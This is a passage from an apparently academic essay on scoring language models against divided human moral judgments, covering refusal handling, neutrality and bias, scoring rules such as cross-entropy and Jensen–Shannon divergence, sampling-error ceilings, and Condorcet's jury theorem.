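The researchers then added a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but most models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin most often, though still much less than people did. The researchers also replaced the coin with other options that avoided choosing between the patients: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models still rarely used them, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5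 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Dickerson and colleagues see a bias towards definite judgments in the models. This may not be overconfidence, because choosing a coin flip doesn't always express uncertainty. Someone might choose it because they are torn, because they don't want to be responsible for a death, or because they firmly believe that every life counts equally and a lottery is the only fair method. Only "I need more information" clearly matches one of the four answers in the euthanasia example, which is that it depends on the details.

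A separate set of scenarios, which earlier researchers designed to divide people, provides stronger evidence of misplaced confidence. The models agreed with people when one patient was better off on every count and over 90% of people made the same choice. But when considerations conflicted, most models often preferred the patient whom the majority had rejected. For example, they tended to put a patient's criminal record above everything else, while people weighed it against whether the patient had children. A model can reasonably disagree with the majority, but if it always gives a firm answer to cases that split people, its user gets no sign that the choice is difficult.

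Training can make a model hesitate more, but teaching it when to hesitate is harder. The researchers used 3,960 decisions by 132 people to train four small models, none of which had ever chosen the coin before. Afterwards the models chose it often, but over 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed over 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. The best of the four matched people's decisions 65.8% of the time, about as often as simple statistical programs fitted to the same data (64.4% and 66.6%). This suggests that people's hesitation may be partly unpredictable, which would make some of the models' errors unavoidable.

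The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the training result shows a risk in rewarding expressions of uncertainty. A score that counts how often a model hesitates would have improved greatly, even though the model mostly hesitated when it shouldn't have.

### How to score a refusal

A survey benchmark needs a rule for replies that don't choose any of the main answers. The researcher can drop them, count them as a separate answer, or prevent them by making the model choose. In the earlier examples, Russo and colleagues dropped Reddit comments that asked for more information, Pew counted "not a moral issue" as an answer, and one test prompt told the model not to begin with "I cannot".

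Suppose a researcher asks a model about euthanasia 100 times. It answers "acceptable" 30 times and "wrong" 10 times, and declines to take a side the other 60 times. The human distribution comes from the Gallup poll (49% "acceptable", 45% "wrong", 6% neither). The gap in the table is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the poll.

| What the researcher does with refusals | Model distribution | Gap from the poll | Score if the gold label is "acceptable" |
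|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them, for people and model alike | 75% acceptable, 25% wrong | 23 points | 75% |
| Counts them as a third answer | 30% acceptable, 10% wrong, 60% declined | 54 points | 30% |
| Prevents them | Between 30% and 90% acceptable | 0 to 38 points | 30% to 90% |

A test that rewarded neutrality would give the same model 60%. The last row is a range because nobody can predict how the 60 refusals would divide if the model had to choose. Forcing a choice can also make answers less stable.

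Dropping refusals is the hardest of these policies to defend. It assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the ones the model gave, but models are likely to decline contested questions more often than easy ones. If a model refuses the 40 most divisive questions out of 100, the researcher grades it only on the 60 least divisive. It makes sense to force a choice when testing which way a model leans, and to count refusals when testing whether it stays neutral. Either way, it would help to publish the refusal rate beside the score.

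The kidney study shows how much a third option can matter. Before training, the four small models matched 54% to 58% of people's decisions when everyone had two options, and 41% to 46% when people could also flip a coin. The models never chose the coin, so each coin flip by a person counted as an error. If the models' accuracy on the remaining cases stayed the same, the extra option would explain the entire drop of 11 to 15 points, and people must have flipped the coin in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

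Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement between graders that mattered most for Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a model might respond to a request for an essay against euthanasia with a polite remark that views differ, but write the opposite essay in full. That pair is biased even though the remark is neutral in tone.

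### Can a model really be neutral?

Critics can object that full neutrality is impossible. On euthanasia, the model has to choose a term before it makes any argument. Many supporters say "assisted dying", and many opponents prefer "assisted suicide". The constitution tells Claude to use neutral terms where it can, but people on each side may regard the other side's term as loaded. The model also has to decide which arguments to include and which sources are reliable. In the kidney cases, someone will get the organ whatever the model does, and even flipping a coin relies on the disputable principle that a 90-year-old should have the same chance as a 32-year-old.

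Developers largely concede that their models are not completely neutral. Askell and Carlsmith write that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero for bias on its own test. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that every model would fail a test that measured enough dimensions of it.

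The best reply is that neutrality comes in degrees. We can tell that a model scoring 96% treats the two sides more equally than one scoring 66% without having a perfectly neutral model for comparison. This seems right as long as the sides are fixed in advance, but someone has to choose them. Both companies mostly used positions from US politics. A midpoint between those may look one-sided in the Netherlands, where euthanasia has been legal since 2002.

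Political pressure can also influence the choice of sides. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argued that the company was bringing Claude into line with current political demands, citing a trait about respecting traditional values. Anthropic dates its use of such traits to early 2024, before that administration took office, which counts against the claim that it adopted them in response to the administration. But the company had recently added the instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and any definition of the middle tends to shift as politics changes.

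### Settled questions

Neutrality can also make a settled question look open. If a child asked a chatbot whether slavery was wrong, the answer "people have different views" would be a grotesque case of false balance.

Developers answer that they ask for balance only where there is no consensus. Under that rule, models don't have to be neutral about slavery today, but many questions fall between clear consensus and clear disagreement. Nearly nine in ten Americans in Gallup's 2026 poll called extramarital affairs wrong. The constitution sets no threshold for whether that counts as consensus, so anyone who tests a model against it has to pick one.

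A deeper problem with relying on consensus is that people can disagree about grave wrongs. Americans were bitterly divided over slavery in 1850, and a chatbot that followed the rule then would have offered the best case for each side. Under the constitution, Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, so consensus isn't its only guide. A defender could add that an accurate account of both cases would have favoured the abolitionists, because their case was much better. That may overestimate how fairly people read arguments that suit their interests.

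Neutrality on such questions seems to have a real drawback, because a neutral model can't be right before the public is. But it also avoids spreading its own mistakes to millions of people. That is a sensible trade while nobody can show that a model's moral judgment is better than the public's.

### Hidden leanings

A model that declines to give an opinion may still lean one way, which can affect which arguments it makes well or what it does on a user's behalf. The user is then less likely to notice the bias than if the model had stated its view. People do seem to detect slants, though. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some popular models as left-leaning. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

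Hall's result can support either side of the argument. The prompt may have made the models fairer, in which case greater trust would be a benefit. But it may have changed only their tone, so that the same leaning could still show up in other tasks, and greater trust would then be a danger.

Paired prompts partly address this by testing for bias in the work a model produces rather than in its stated opinions. If a model's stated position on euthanasia is neutral but its essay for legalisation is much better than its essay against, the test should detect the bias. A test of single replies would still miss a bias that appears over a long conversation, or in an agent's decisions about which charity to recommend or which patient to call first.

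Alternatively, the model could tell users which way it leans so that they can allow for it. This is more open, but it brings back the influence on people's moral views that Lyu and colleagues measured. Developers could avoid some of this by publishing the answers a model gives when it has to choose in the technical documents released with it. Journalists and researchers could then check the model's work for that leaning, and the model wouldn't have to explain its politics to someone asking about a dying parent before answering them.

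## What each scoring rule rewards

Developers can train a model to raise its score, so a scoring rule also shapes how models behave. Different rules can reward different behavior, as the care-home question with its 70–30 split shows. Suppose one model always answers "acceptable", another gives that answer in 70% of its replies, and a simple program chooses its answer by flipping a coin.

| | Matches the majority label | Agrees with a randomly chosen person | Distance from the human distribution |
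|---|---|---|---|
| Committed model (always "acceptable") | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Matching model ("acceptable" 70% of the time) | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

The matching model agrees with a random person 58% of the time because both say "acceptable" in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "unacceptable" in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to change for it to match the human distribution.

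The committed model scores best in the first two columns and worst in the third, where it does worse than the coin. If a share p of people holds the majority view, the committed model's distance is 1 − p and the coin's is p − 0.5, so the coin does better whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. If 95% of people agree, the distances are 0.05 for the committed model and 0.45 for the coin. The choice of rule therefore matters most on contested questions.

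### Why accuracy rewards committing

Suppose a model answers "acceptable" with probability q. Its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected score rises steadily with q, the probability that the model answers "acceptable", so the model does best by always giving that answer. Always giving the majority answer would still be best if people split 51 to 49, although it would score only one percentage point higher than flipping a coin. A model that could predict the exact split would score no higher than one that could only identify the larger side.

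To reward that knowledge, a researcher can score the probabilities a model gives instead of a single answer. A common choice is cross-entropy. For each person, the researcher takes the probability that the model gave to that person's answer, calculates the negative of its natural logarithm, and then averages over everyone. Lower is better. For the care-home question, the result is

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

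The expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.611. The coin scores 0.693, and a model that puts 90% on "acceptable" scores 0.765. The committed model's score is infinite because it gave zero probability to an answer that 30% of people chose.

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Another is the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. The matching model scores 0.21, the coin 0.25 and the committed model 0.30, so the Brier score also favours matching, but it penalises overconfidence less than cross-entropy does.

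A proper scoring rule makes a model's advice vary only if the researcher scores the probabilities the model uses to pick its words, rather than percentages it states.

Both incentives seem to operate when developers train a model. The model first learns to predict text, and cross-entropy pushes it to give some probability to everything people write. Later training rewards the replies that graders like best, which favours giving one good answer. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to explain their results on 20 datasets of human answers, which range from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. They compared 13 models before and after the later training. On questions where people mostly agreed, the training improved the match with human answers by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions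 the training made the match worse. For a question with two answers, the turning point was a split of about 76 to 24. The care-home question is slightly more divided than that, so it falls in the range where training made the match worse.

However, Hu and colleagues read word probabilities directly from the earlier versions but asked the later versions to state percentages. Part of the pattern may therefore come from this difference in method rather than from training.

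Newer models also rank differently under the two kinds of rule. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality questions. GPT-5.6 Sol came 4th at predicting individual people's answers but 11th at matching the distribution of answers. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, came 18th at predicting individual answers and 2nd at matching the distribution. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation in human answers, while Centaur reproduced 93%. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were in the top three on both lists. These tasks don't include moral questions, where the rankings could differ.

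### Three measures of distance

Researchers who compare whole distributions have several measures to choose from. Total variation distance, used in the table above, adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the result:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the model distribution, and the sum runs over every possible answer y. The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. With only two answers, it is the gap between the human and model shares for either answer, which Russo and colleagues measured on Reddit dilemmas.

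Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on cross-entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the extra cross-entropy a model incurs by reporting Q when the true shares are P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

It becomes infinite if the model rules out an answer that anyone gave. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

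With logarithms to base 2, Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1. On the care-home question, the committed model scores 0.17 and the coin 0.03, a much larger gap than under total variation, because Jensen–Shannon divergence heavily penalises a model for never giving an answer that some people give. The two measures can also rank the committed model and the coin in opposite orders. If people split 80 to 20, total variation puts the committed model ahead (0.20 against 0.30), while Jensen–Shannon divergence puts the coin ahead (0.07 against 0.11).

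Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of this divergence. The committed model's divergence of 0.17 corresponds to a distance of 0.41, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which quantity they used and the base of the logarithm.

Both measures ignore the order of the answers. They count replacing "strongly agree" with "agree" as no smaller an error than replacing it with "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes the order into account. It treats the shares as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale.

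Suppose the polling firm had offered a four-point scale for the statement that the care-home move is acceptable:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | | |
| Mild model | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.20 |
| Polarised model | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.30 |

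The mild model moves 20% of the answers by one step, and the polarised model moves 10% by three steps. The polarised model scores better on Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the mild model scores better on Wasserstein distance. The mild model keeps the split between agreement and disagreement at 70 to 30, while the polarised model changes it to 60 to 40. Most people would probably say the mild model is closer.

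Wasserstein distance seems the better choice for an ordered scale, but it makes no sense for answers without an order, such as a list of religions. It also treats every step as equally large, although moving from "agree" to "disagree" is arguably a bigger change than moving from "strongly agree" to "agree". *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Wasserstein distance to the ordered answers in an international opinion dataset and Jensen–Shannon distance to the rest. Using either measure alone for every question supported the same conclusions.

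The choice of score matters more when a researcher wants to say how close a model is to people than when the goal is only to find which of two methods is closer. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' simulated answers to a security survey with people's answers. The simulated answers looked consistently closer to people's under a Jensen–Shannon score than under one based on chi-square, another measure of the difference between distributions.

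### What a good total can hide

A model can have a small distance and still make serious errors, most simply when its errors about different groups cancel out. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the answers of an 80–20 group and a 20–80 group, so the total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group. If those groups were adults under and over 75 answering the care-home question, the model could describe older people as mostly in favour of such moves when most of them object, and the overall distance would still be 0.

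Researchers can detect this by calculating the distance separately for each group. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading models to simulate particular groups, the models' answers matched less closely than they did for the general population on the same questions. The drop was largest when groups were defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and small when they were defined by gender (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

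A model can also leave out a rare answer and still score well. Wu and Bodhwani describe a question on which 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose the three answers, and a model that gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The model's total variation distance is only 0.1, although it never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A model that gave 60%, 30% and 10% would have the same distance while including all three answers. The two models' Jensen–Shannon divergences differ, at 0.057 and 0.010, but an average over hundreds of questions could easily hide the difference. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend a separate check on rare but credible answers.

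Finally, a model can match the distribution of human answers to every question and still combine the answers in ways that hardly anyone does. For example, a population might be split evenly on euthanasia and on abortion, with everyone who accepts one also accepting the other. A simulation that answers each question by an independent coin toss matches both distributions, but half of its simulated people accept one practice and reject the other, which nobody in the population does.

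In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They had a small model, Phi-3, answer like ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, either by telling it in the prompt which group to imitate or by using versions that earlier researchers had trained on Reddit posts from each group. The trained versions were closer to the human answers, question by question, for eight of the ten groups.

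The researchers then calculated how strongly answers to each pair of questions were correlated across the groups, and compared the pattern with the human one. Identical patterns would score 1, and two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.999. The trained versions scored 0.090 and the prompted model 0.158. Both did very badly, and the trained versions did worse even though they had done better on single questions. They came slightly closer to the human data on the size of the correlations, though.

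These correlations are between the average answers of ten groups, not between the answers of individuals. The researchers also asked each question separately, so the results can't show whether a simulated individual's views fit together. Testing that would require a model to fill in whole questionnaires, one person at a time. The result also comes from a single small model, but *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in another model. The setup that came closest to people on single questions had a correlation pattern that differed from the human one by 1.62. Differences between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 on the same measure.

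### Sampling error and the best attainable score

The human distribution is itself an estimate, since a different sample of people would give slightly different shares. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a share p and n people is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 70% of a community holds a view, the standard error of the measured share is about 0.16 with eight people and 0.014 with 1,000. Eight is the median number of votes in the Scruples dataset of Reddit anecdotes. With eight votes, a 70% majority in the whole community could easily show up as four to four or seven to one.

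Because of sampling error, even a model that gave the true shares of exactly 70% and 30% would have an average distance of 0.13 from the votes of eight random people. The coin's average distance would be 0.22 and the committed model's 0.30. The matching model would still be the closest, but by less than if distance were measured against the true shares.

With only one annotator per question, the incentive reverses. Every observed distribution is 100% to 0%, so the committed model's average distance is 0.30, while the matching model's is 0.42. A researcher who calculates total variation from single labels is effectively measuring accuracy. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, because its expected value is lowest at the true shares no matter how few annotators there are.

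Scoring groups separately to avoid cancellation between them also increases sampling error. If a researcher divides 1,000 respondents into 20 equal groups, the estimate for each group of 50 has a standard error of about 0.065. A small difference between a model and one of these groups may be due to chance.

Sampling the model's answers adds more error. If every dilemma in Russo and colleagues' study had exactly 32 human judgments and 32 model replies, a model whose underlying shares matched the human ones exactly would still show an average gap of roughly 8 points across their range of dilemmas. They reported the same gap after adding value profiles to the prompt, so their method may have come about as close as the test could detect.

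Because of such floors, a score needs to be reported with the best attainable value. Huang and colleagues estimated this value for *BehaviorBench* by repeatedly drawing new samples from the human answers and measuring their distance from the original answers. On average, the best model on each task was 4.6 times as far from the original answers as the new samples were, so sampling error explains only a small part of the gap.

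Lourie and colleagues developed a more elaborate method for Scruples, which they call BEST. It estimates the score of an imaginary "oracle" that knows the true share of the community behind each answer, but not how the particular voters happened to vote:

1. Treat the votes on each anecdote as random draws from unknown true shares.
2. Assume that the true shares across all anecdotes follow a Dirichlet distribution, and find the version of it that best fits the votes.
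3. For each anecdote, combine this general pattern with the actual votes to work out which true shares are plausible. Seven votes to none suggests a large majority, but not necessarily a unanimous community.
4. Average the oracle's score over all the plausible shares.

In simulations where the researchers knew the true cross-entropy, the estimate was off by 0.1% for data like the anecdotes and by 1.1% with only three votes per item.

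The best model scored a cross-entropy of 1.030 on the anecdotes, where the best attainable score was 0.742. Of the forum's verdicts, 54% blamed the other person and 30% the story's author. A program that reported the forum's overall shares of the five possible verdicts for every story, without reading any of them, would score roughly 1.13. The model covered only about a quarter of the distance from that score to the best attainable one. It covered two thirds of the distance from 1.609, the score of a program that gave each verdict a probability of 20%, but that baseline ignores how uneven the verdicts are. The model dates from around 2020, and current models would presumably do much better.

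A fair report therefore needs a simple baseline as well as a ceiling. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends both, and warns that a leaderboard comparing only language models can hide the fact that all of them do worse than basic statistics. Hu and colleagues build a baseline into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where U gives every answer the same probability. An even guess gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. On the care-home question alone, the committed model would get −50. When people split evenly, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers use the average of TV(P, U) over each dataset instead. Of the 45 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the best scored 40.8 and ten scored below 0.

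### Unsure models and divided people

If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 50%, this could mean that people are evenly split, or that nearly all of them agree but the model can't predict on which answer. Neither is moral uncertainty, since both concern what people think, not what is right. The difference matters to anyone using the prediction, because it would be misleading to call the question divisive in the second case.

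Lourie and colleagues separated the two by changing the last step of their models. Instead of one probability per answer, the model produces one positive number per answer, and together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible splits. The ratio between the numbers gives the expected split, and their total shows how sure the model is of it. For the care-home question, three different outputs could all have an expected split of 70 to 30:

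| Output for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" | Standard deviation of the predicted share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 0.05 | People are divided, about 70 to 30 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.14 | People are probably divided, but the split could easily be 55 to 45 or 85 to 15 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.32 | People probably lean heavily to one side, most likely "acceptable" |

The researchers train such a model by rewarding it for making the observed vote counts probable, using a formula called the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood. The number of votes matters because a 70-to-30 split is much stronger evidence of a divided community than a 7-to-3 split, even though the shares are identical.

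The method slightly improved the better of the researchers' two models, lowering its cross-entropy on the anecdotes from 1.046 to 1.030. The improvement probably came from using all the votes instead of the majority label, because the same model did equally well on the development data when it was trained on the plain shares of votes, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty (both versions scored 1.027). The method's main benefit is the extra information in its output, which cross-entropy doesn't reward.

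### Three ways to obtain a model distribution

All these scores also depend on whether the researcher takes the model's distribution from its token probabilities for the answer options, from repeated sampling, or from stated percentages.

Token probabilities and repeated sampling should agree if the model replies with a single letter, because it picks the letter at random according to those probabilities. In practice, they can differ because models often write some reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the start of the reply don't reflect that reasoning. Many researchers also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.5, a model with a 70% probability of "acceptable" would answer "acceptable" about 84% of the time.

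Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on the method. They asked models to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women on political issues, global values and books. They had the model write 30 answers in a single reply instead of sampling it repeatedly. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers for three of the models.

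| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.363. All three models did better than that when they stated percentages, and worse when the researchers read their token probabilities. The order of the models also reversed, with GPT-4 best by its stated percentages and worst by its token probabilities.

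An experiment suggests why. The researchers told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model could state the bias accurately, and a string of 30 simulated flips came fairly close to it, but the token probabilities for a single flip were far from it. The models tested are old, but the problem appears to persist. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a review from November 2026, still lists it among the known failures of language models.

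Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, also found that stated percentages came closest to people's answers. On a scale based on Wasserstein distance, where 100 is a perfect match, stated percentages averaged 80.1, compared with 64.0 for repeated sampling and 64.1 for asking the question in several paraphrases. But the researchers drew only five samples per question. Five answers can't represent a 70–30 split exactly, and the standard error would be 0.20, so sampling error probably explains some of the gap. When the researchers learned a correction from a sample of human answers and applied it to other questions, the differences almost vanished, and the three averages were 85.1, 84.6 and 84.6.

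Most of the newer general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* were again more accurate when they stated percentages than when the researchers sampled their answers. Rankings by the two methods had a correlation of 0.51, so models that describe people well tend to simulate them fairly well too. Centaur was an exception, ranking second when sampled and last when it stated percentages.

Stated percentages have become common because they score well, which is why *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them. But a higher score doesn't make a method right for every purpose. To find out what a deployed chatbot will tell users who ask for advice, a researcher should still sample replies with the same settings and instructions. Token probabilities suit models trained only to continue text, because these models may not follow a request for percentages.

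Meister and colleagues suggest getting around the weakness in sampling by asking the model for percentages and using an ordinary random-number generator to draw the answers. This would suit a survey simulation. But a developer could also use it to greatly improve a chatbot's distance score with a few lines of code, without changing how the model reasons when someone asks whether to move a parent into a care home.

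## Whether disagreement is evidence about the right answer

A model can match the care-home poll perfectly and still give bad advice if the 700 people who answered "acceptable" were wrong. Philosophers have long argued about whether so many people could be wrong and how much their number should count. Anyone who scores a model against human answers takes a position on these questions, usually without saying so.

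### From "most people think so" to "it is so"

The simplest argument for a majority label has one premise and a conclusion:

1. Most people judge that moving the parent is acceptable.
2. Therefore, moving the parent is acceptable.

The premise is a fact about people, and the conclusion is a moral claim that doesn't follow from it. In the 18th century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that some writers call this gap Hume's Law, although scholars disagree about how to read Hume's passage. A modest version is enough to show that the argument needs another premise, which its proponents have to defend.

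One possible premise is that whatever most people judge acceptable *is* acceptable. This makes the argument valid, but it also means that a majority can never be wrong and that every moral reformer is mistaken until enough people agree. A weaker premise is that most people are usually right about what is acceptable. This makes the conclusion only probable, but we can at least ask whether the premise is true.

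The same gap affects the argument for matching the human distribution. If 70% of people say an act is acceptable, it doesn't follow that a model should say so in 70% of its replies. Including the minority's answers describes human opinion more completely, but it doesn't explain why a model should imitate that opinion. The argument needs a further premise, and it is a strange one, since we don't normally think a person should voice each opinion as often as their neighbours do.

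Someone could instead appeal to fairness. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) separates epistemic reasons for letting a group decide, which concern getting the right answer, from procedural ones, such as a right to an equal opportunity for influence. If a chatbot affects millions of people, perhaps they should have a say in what it tells them, whether or not they are wise. This respectable argument could support either a majority label or a distribution. But it requires something like a vote among the people affected, and labels from a few paid annotators who weren't told they were voting don't meet that requirement.

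A purely descriptive test avoids Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and the Delphi team defended their model on similar grounds, saying that it reported what people think. But anyone who trains a model to score higher on such a test, or calls a higher-scoring model more ethical, assumes that agreeing with these people is good. Hume's problem therefore returns once someone uses the test to decide how a model should behave, which is what most people want a moral benchmark for.

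### Condorcet's case for counting heads

The best argument that majorities are usually right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, and the voters are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

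P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The voters behave like tosses of a slightly biased coin. A few tosses can easily mislead, but over many tosses the bias nearly always shows. The last column shows that, for the same reason, if people are even slightly worse than chance, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

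Someone who builds a benchmark faces the converse problem. They know how the vote went and want to know how likely the winning answer is to be right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the answer from Condorcet's assumptions:

P(majority is right | vote) = r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

Here m is the margin (votes for the winning answer minus votes against it), and r is the probability we gave that answer before seeing the vote. The formula doesn't include the percentage in favour, so, as List points out, a vote of 507 to 493 (a margin of 14) is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0 (a margin of 12).

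Suppose voters are each right 60% of the time and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. A vote of 4 to 1 then makes the majority's answer 77% likely to be right, and so does a vote of 52 to 49. A 4-to-1 vote was enough for an example to enter three of the five parts of ETHICS. A vote of 7 to 3 makes the majority's answer 84% likely to be right, and a vote of 700 to 300 makes it practically certain. If the winning answer had instead seemed only 10% likely beforehand, a vote of 7 to 3 would raise that to just 36%.

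The formula assumes that people are equally good at recognising either answer when it is correct. List shows that without this assumption, the total number of voters matters as well as the margin.

If Condorcet's assumptions held for moral questions, they would favour a single gold label over a distribution. If each person is right 70% of the time, about 300 people in 1,000 will answer a question wrongly. The 300 "unacceptable" answers would then be the expected errors of a fairly reliable crowd, and a model that reproduced them would be reproducing mistakes. Researchers who want to keep the minority's answers need a reason to think the assumptions fail.

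### Do moral judgments meet the conditions?

Annotators who work alone can't copy each other, but this doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes also go wrong together when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language or a hot room. For moral judgments, the common causes presumably include religion, law, upbringing and what people have recently seen on television. The wording of the question is another, since a phrase that misleads one annotator will probably mislead others too.

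Suppose that on 80% of moral questions, people's shared assumptions are helpful and each person has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20%, the shared assumptions are misleading and each person has only a 30% chance. The average person is right 62% of the time, and Condorcet's formula gives a majority of 101 such people a 99% chance of being right. In fact, the majority will be right only about 80% of the time, even in a group of a million, because it almost always fails on the misleading questions.

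This follows a theorem that the encyclopedia gives as a more realistic replacement for Condorcet's. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. We can't tell from the size of the majority whether it is wrong, either. In the example, about 70% of people agree on the right answer to a helpful question, and about 70% agree on the wrong answer to a misleading one.

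Slavery is a historical case of widespread agreement on a wrong answer. It was legal and ordinary in ancient Athens and colonial Virginia, and most free people there seem to have accepted it. Their judgments had common sources in law, custom and religious teaching, and many of them profited from the practice. A researcher who applied Condorcet's formula to their opinions would have become practically certain that slavery was acceptable, without counting the views of the enslaved people, who knew most about it.

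One argument for trusting majorities is that later ones condemned slavery, which suggests that people judge better after a long public argument. That seems right, and according to the encyclopedia, deliberation usually does improve judgment, though it can also spread errors and let bad opinion leaders take over. But people living in a period when the majority is wrong can't learn that from a poll. Our confidence that slavery was wrong also doesn't depend on how many people agree, and few of us would give it up if a new survey found that most people disagreed.

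Competence is even harder to establish than independence. We can measure how often people are right about arithmetic by checking their answers with a calculator, but to measure how often they are right about care homes, we would need the correct answers to many similar moral questions, which we were hoping to learn from the vote. Romeijn and Atkinson offer a partial solution in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. They start by treating the possible levels of competence as equally likely, then use the vote itself to update those probabilities. The result depends heavily on which levels count as possible. Someone who thinks people are as likely to be right 40% of the time as 60% would learn nothing from a vote of any size, because the two possibilities cancel out.

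Condorcet's argument therefore works best where we already have some reason to trust people's judgment and know of no shared influence that would mislead them. "I kicked my dog" is probably such a case. The care-home question is less clear, because many of the adults polled may one day have to look after a parent, and "acceptable" would be a convenient answer for them.

### What a gold label or a distribution stands for

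Condorcet's argument also assumes that there is a correct answer for the majority to find, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014) calls it unclear whether moral judgments express factual claims, non-factual attitudes or something in between. The main positions on this question differ in how they interpret the two targets, one correct answer and the spread of human views.

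| Position | What it holds | What a gold label stands for | What a distribution stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks | An estimate of the truth, which may be wrong | A spread of estimates, some of them mistaken |
| Relativism | Moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a culture or person | What one group's standards imply | A mixture of standards, or different readings of a shared one |
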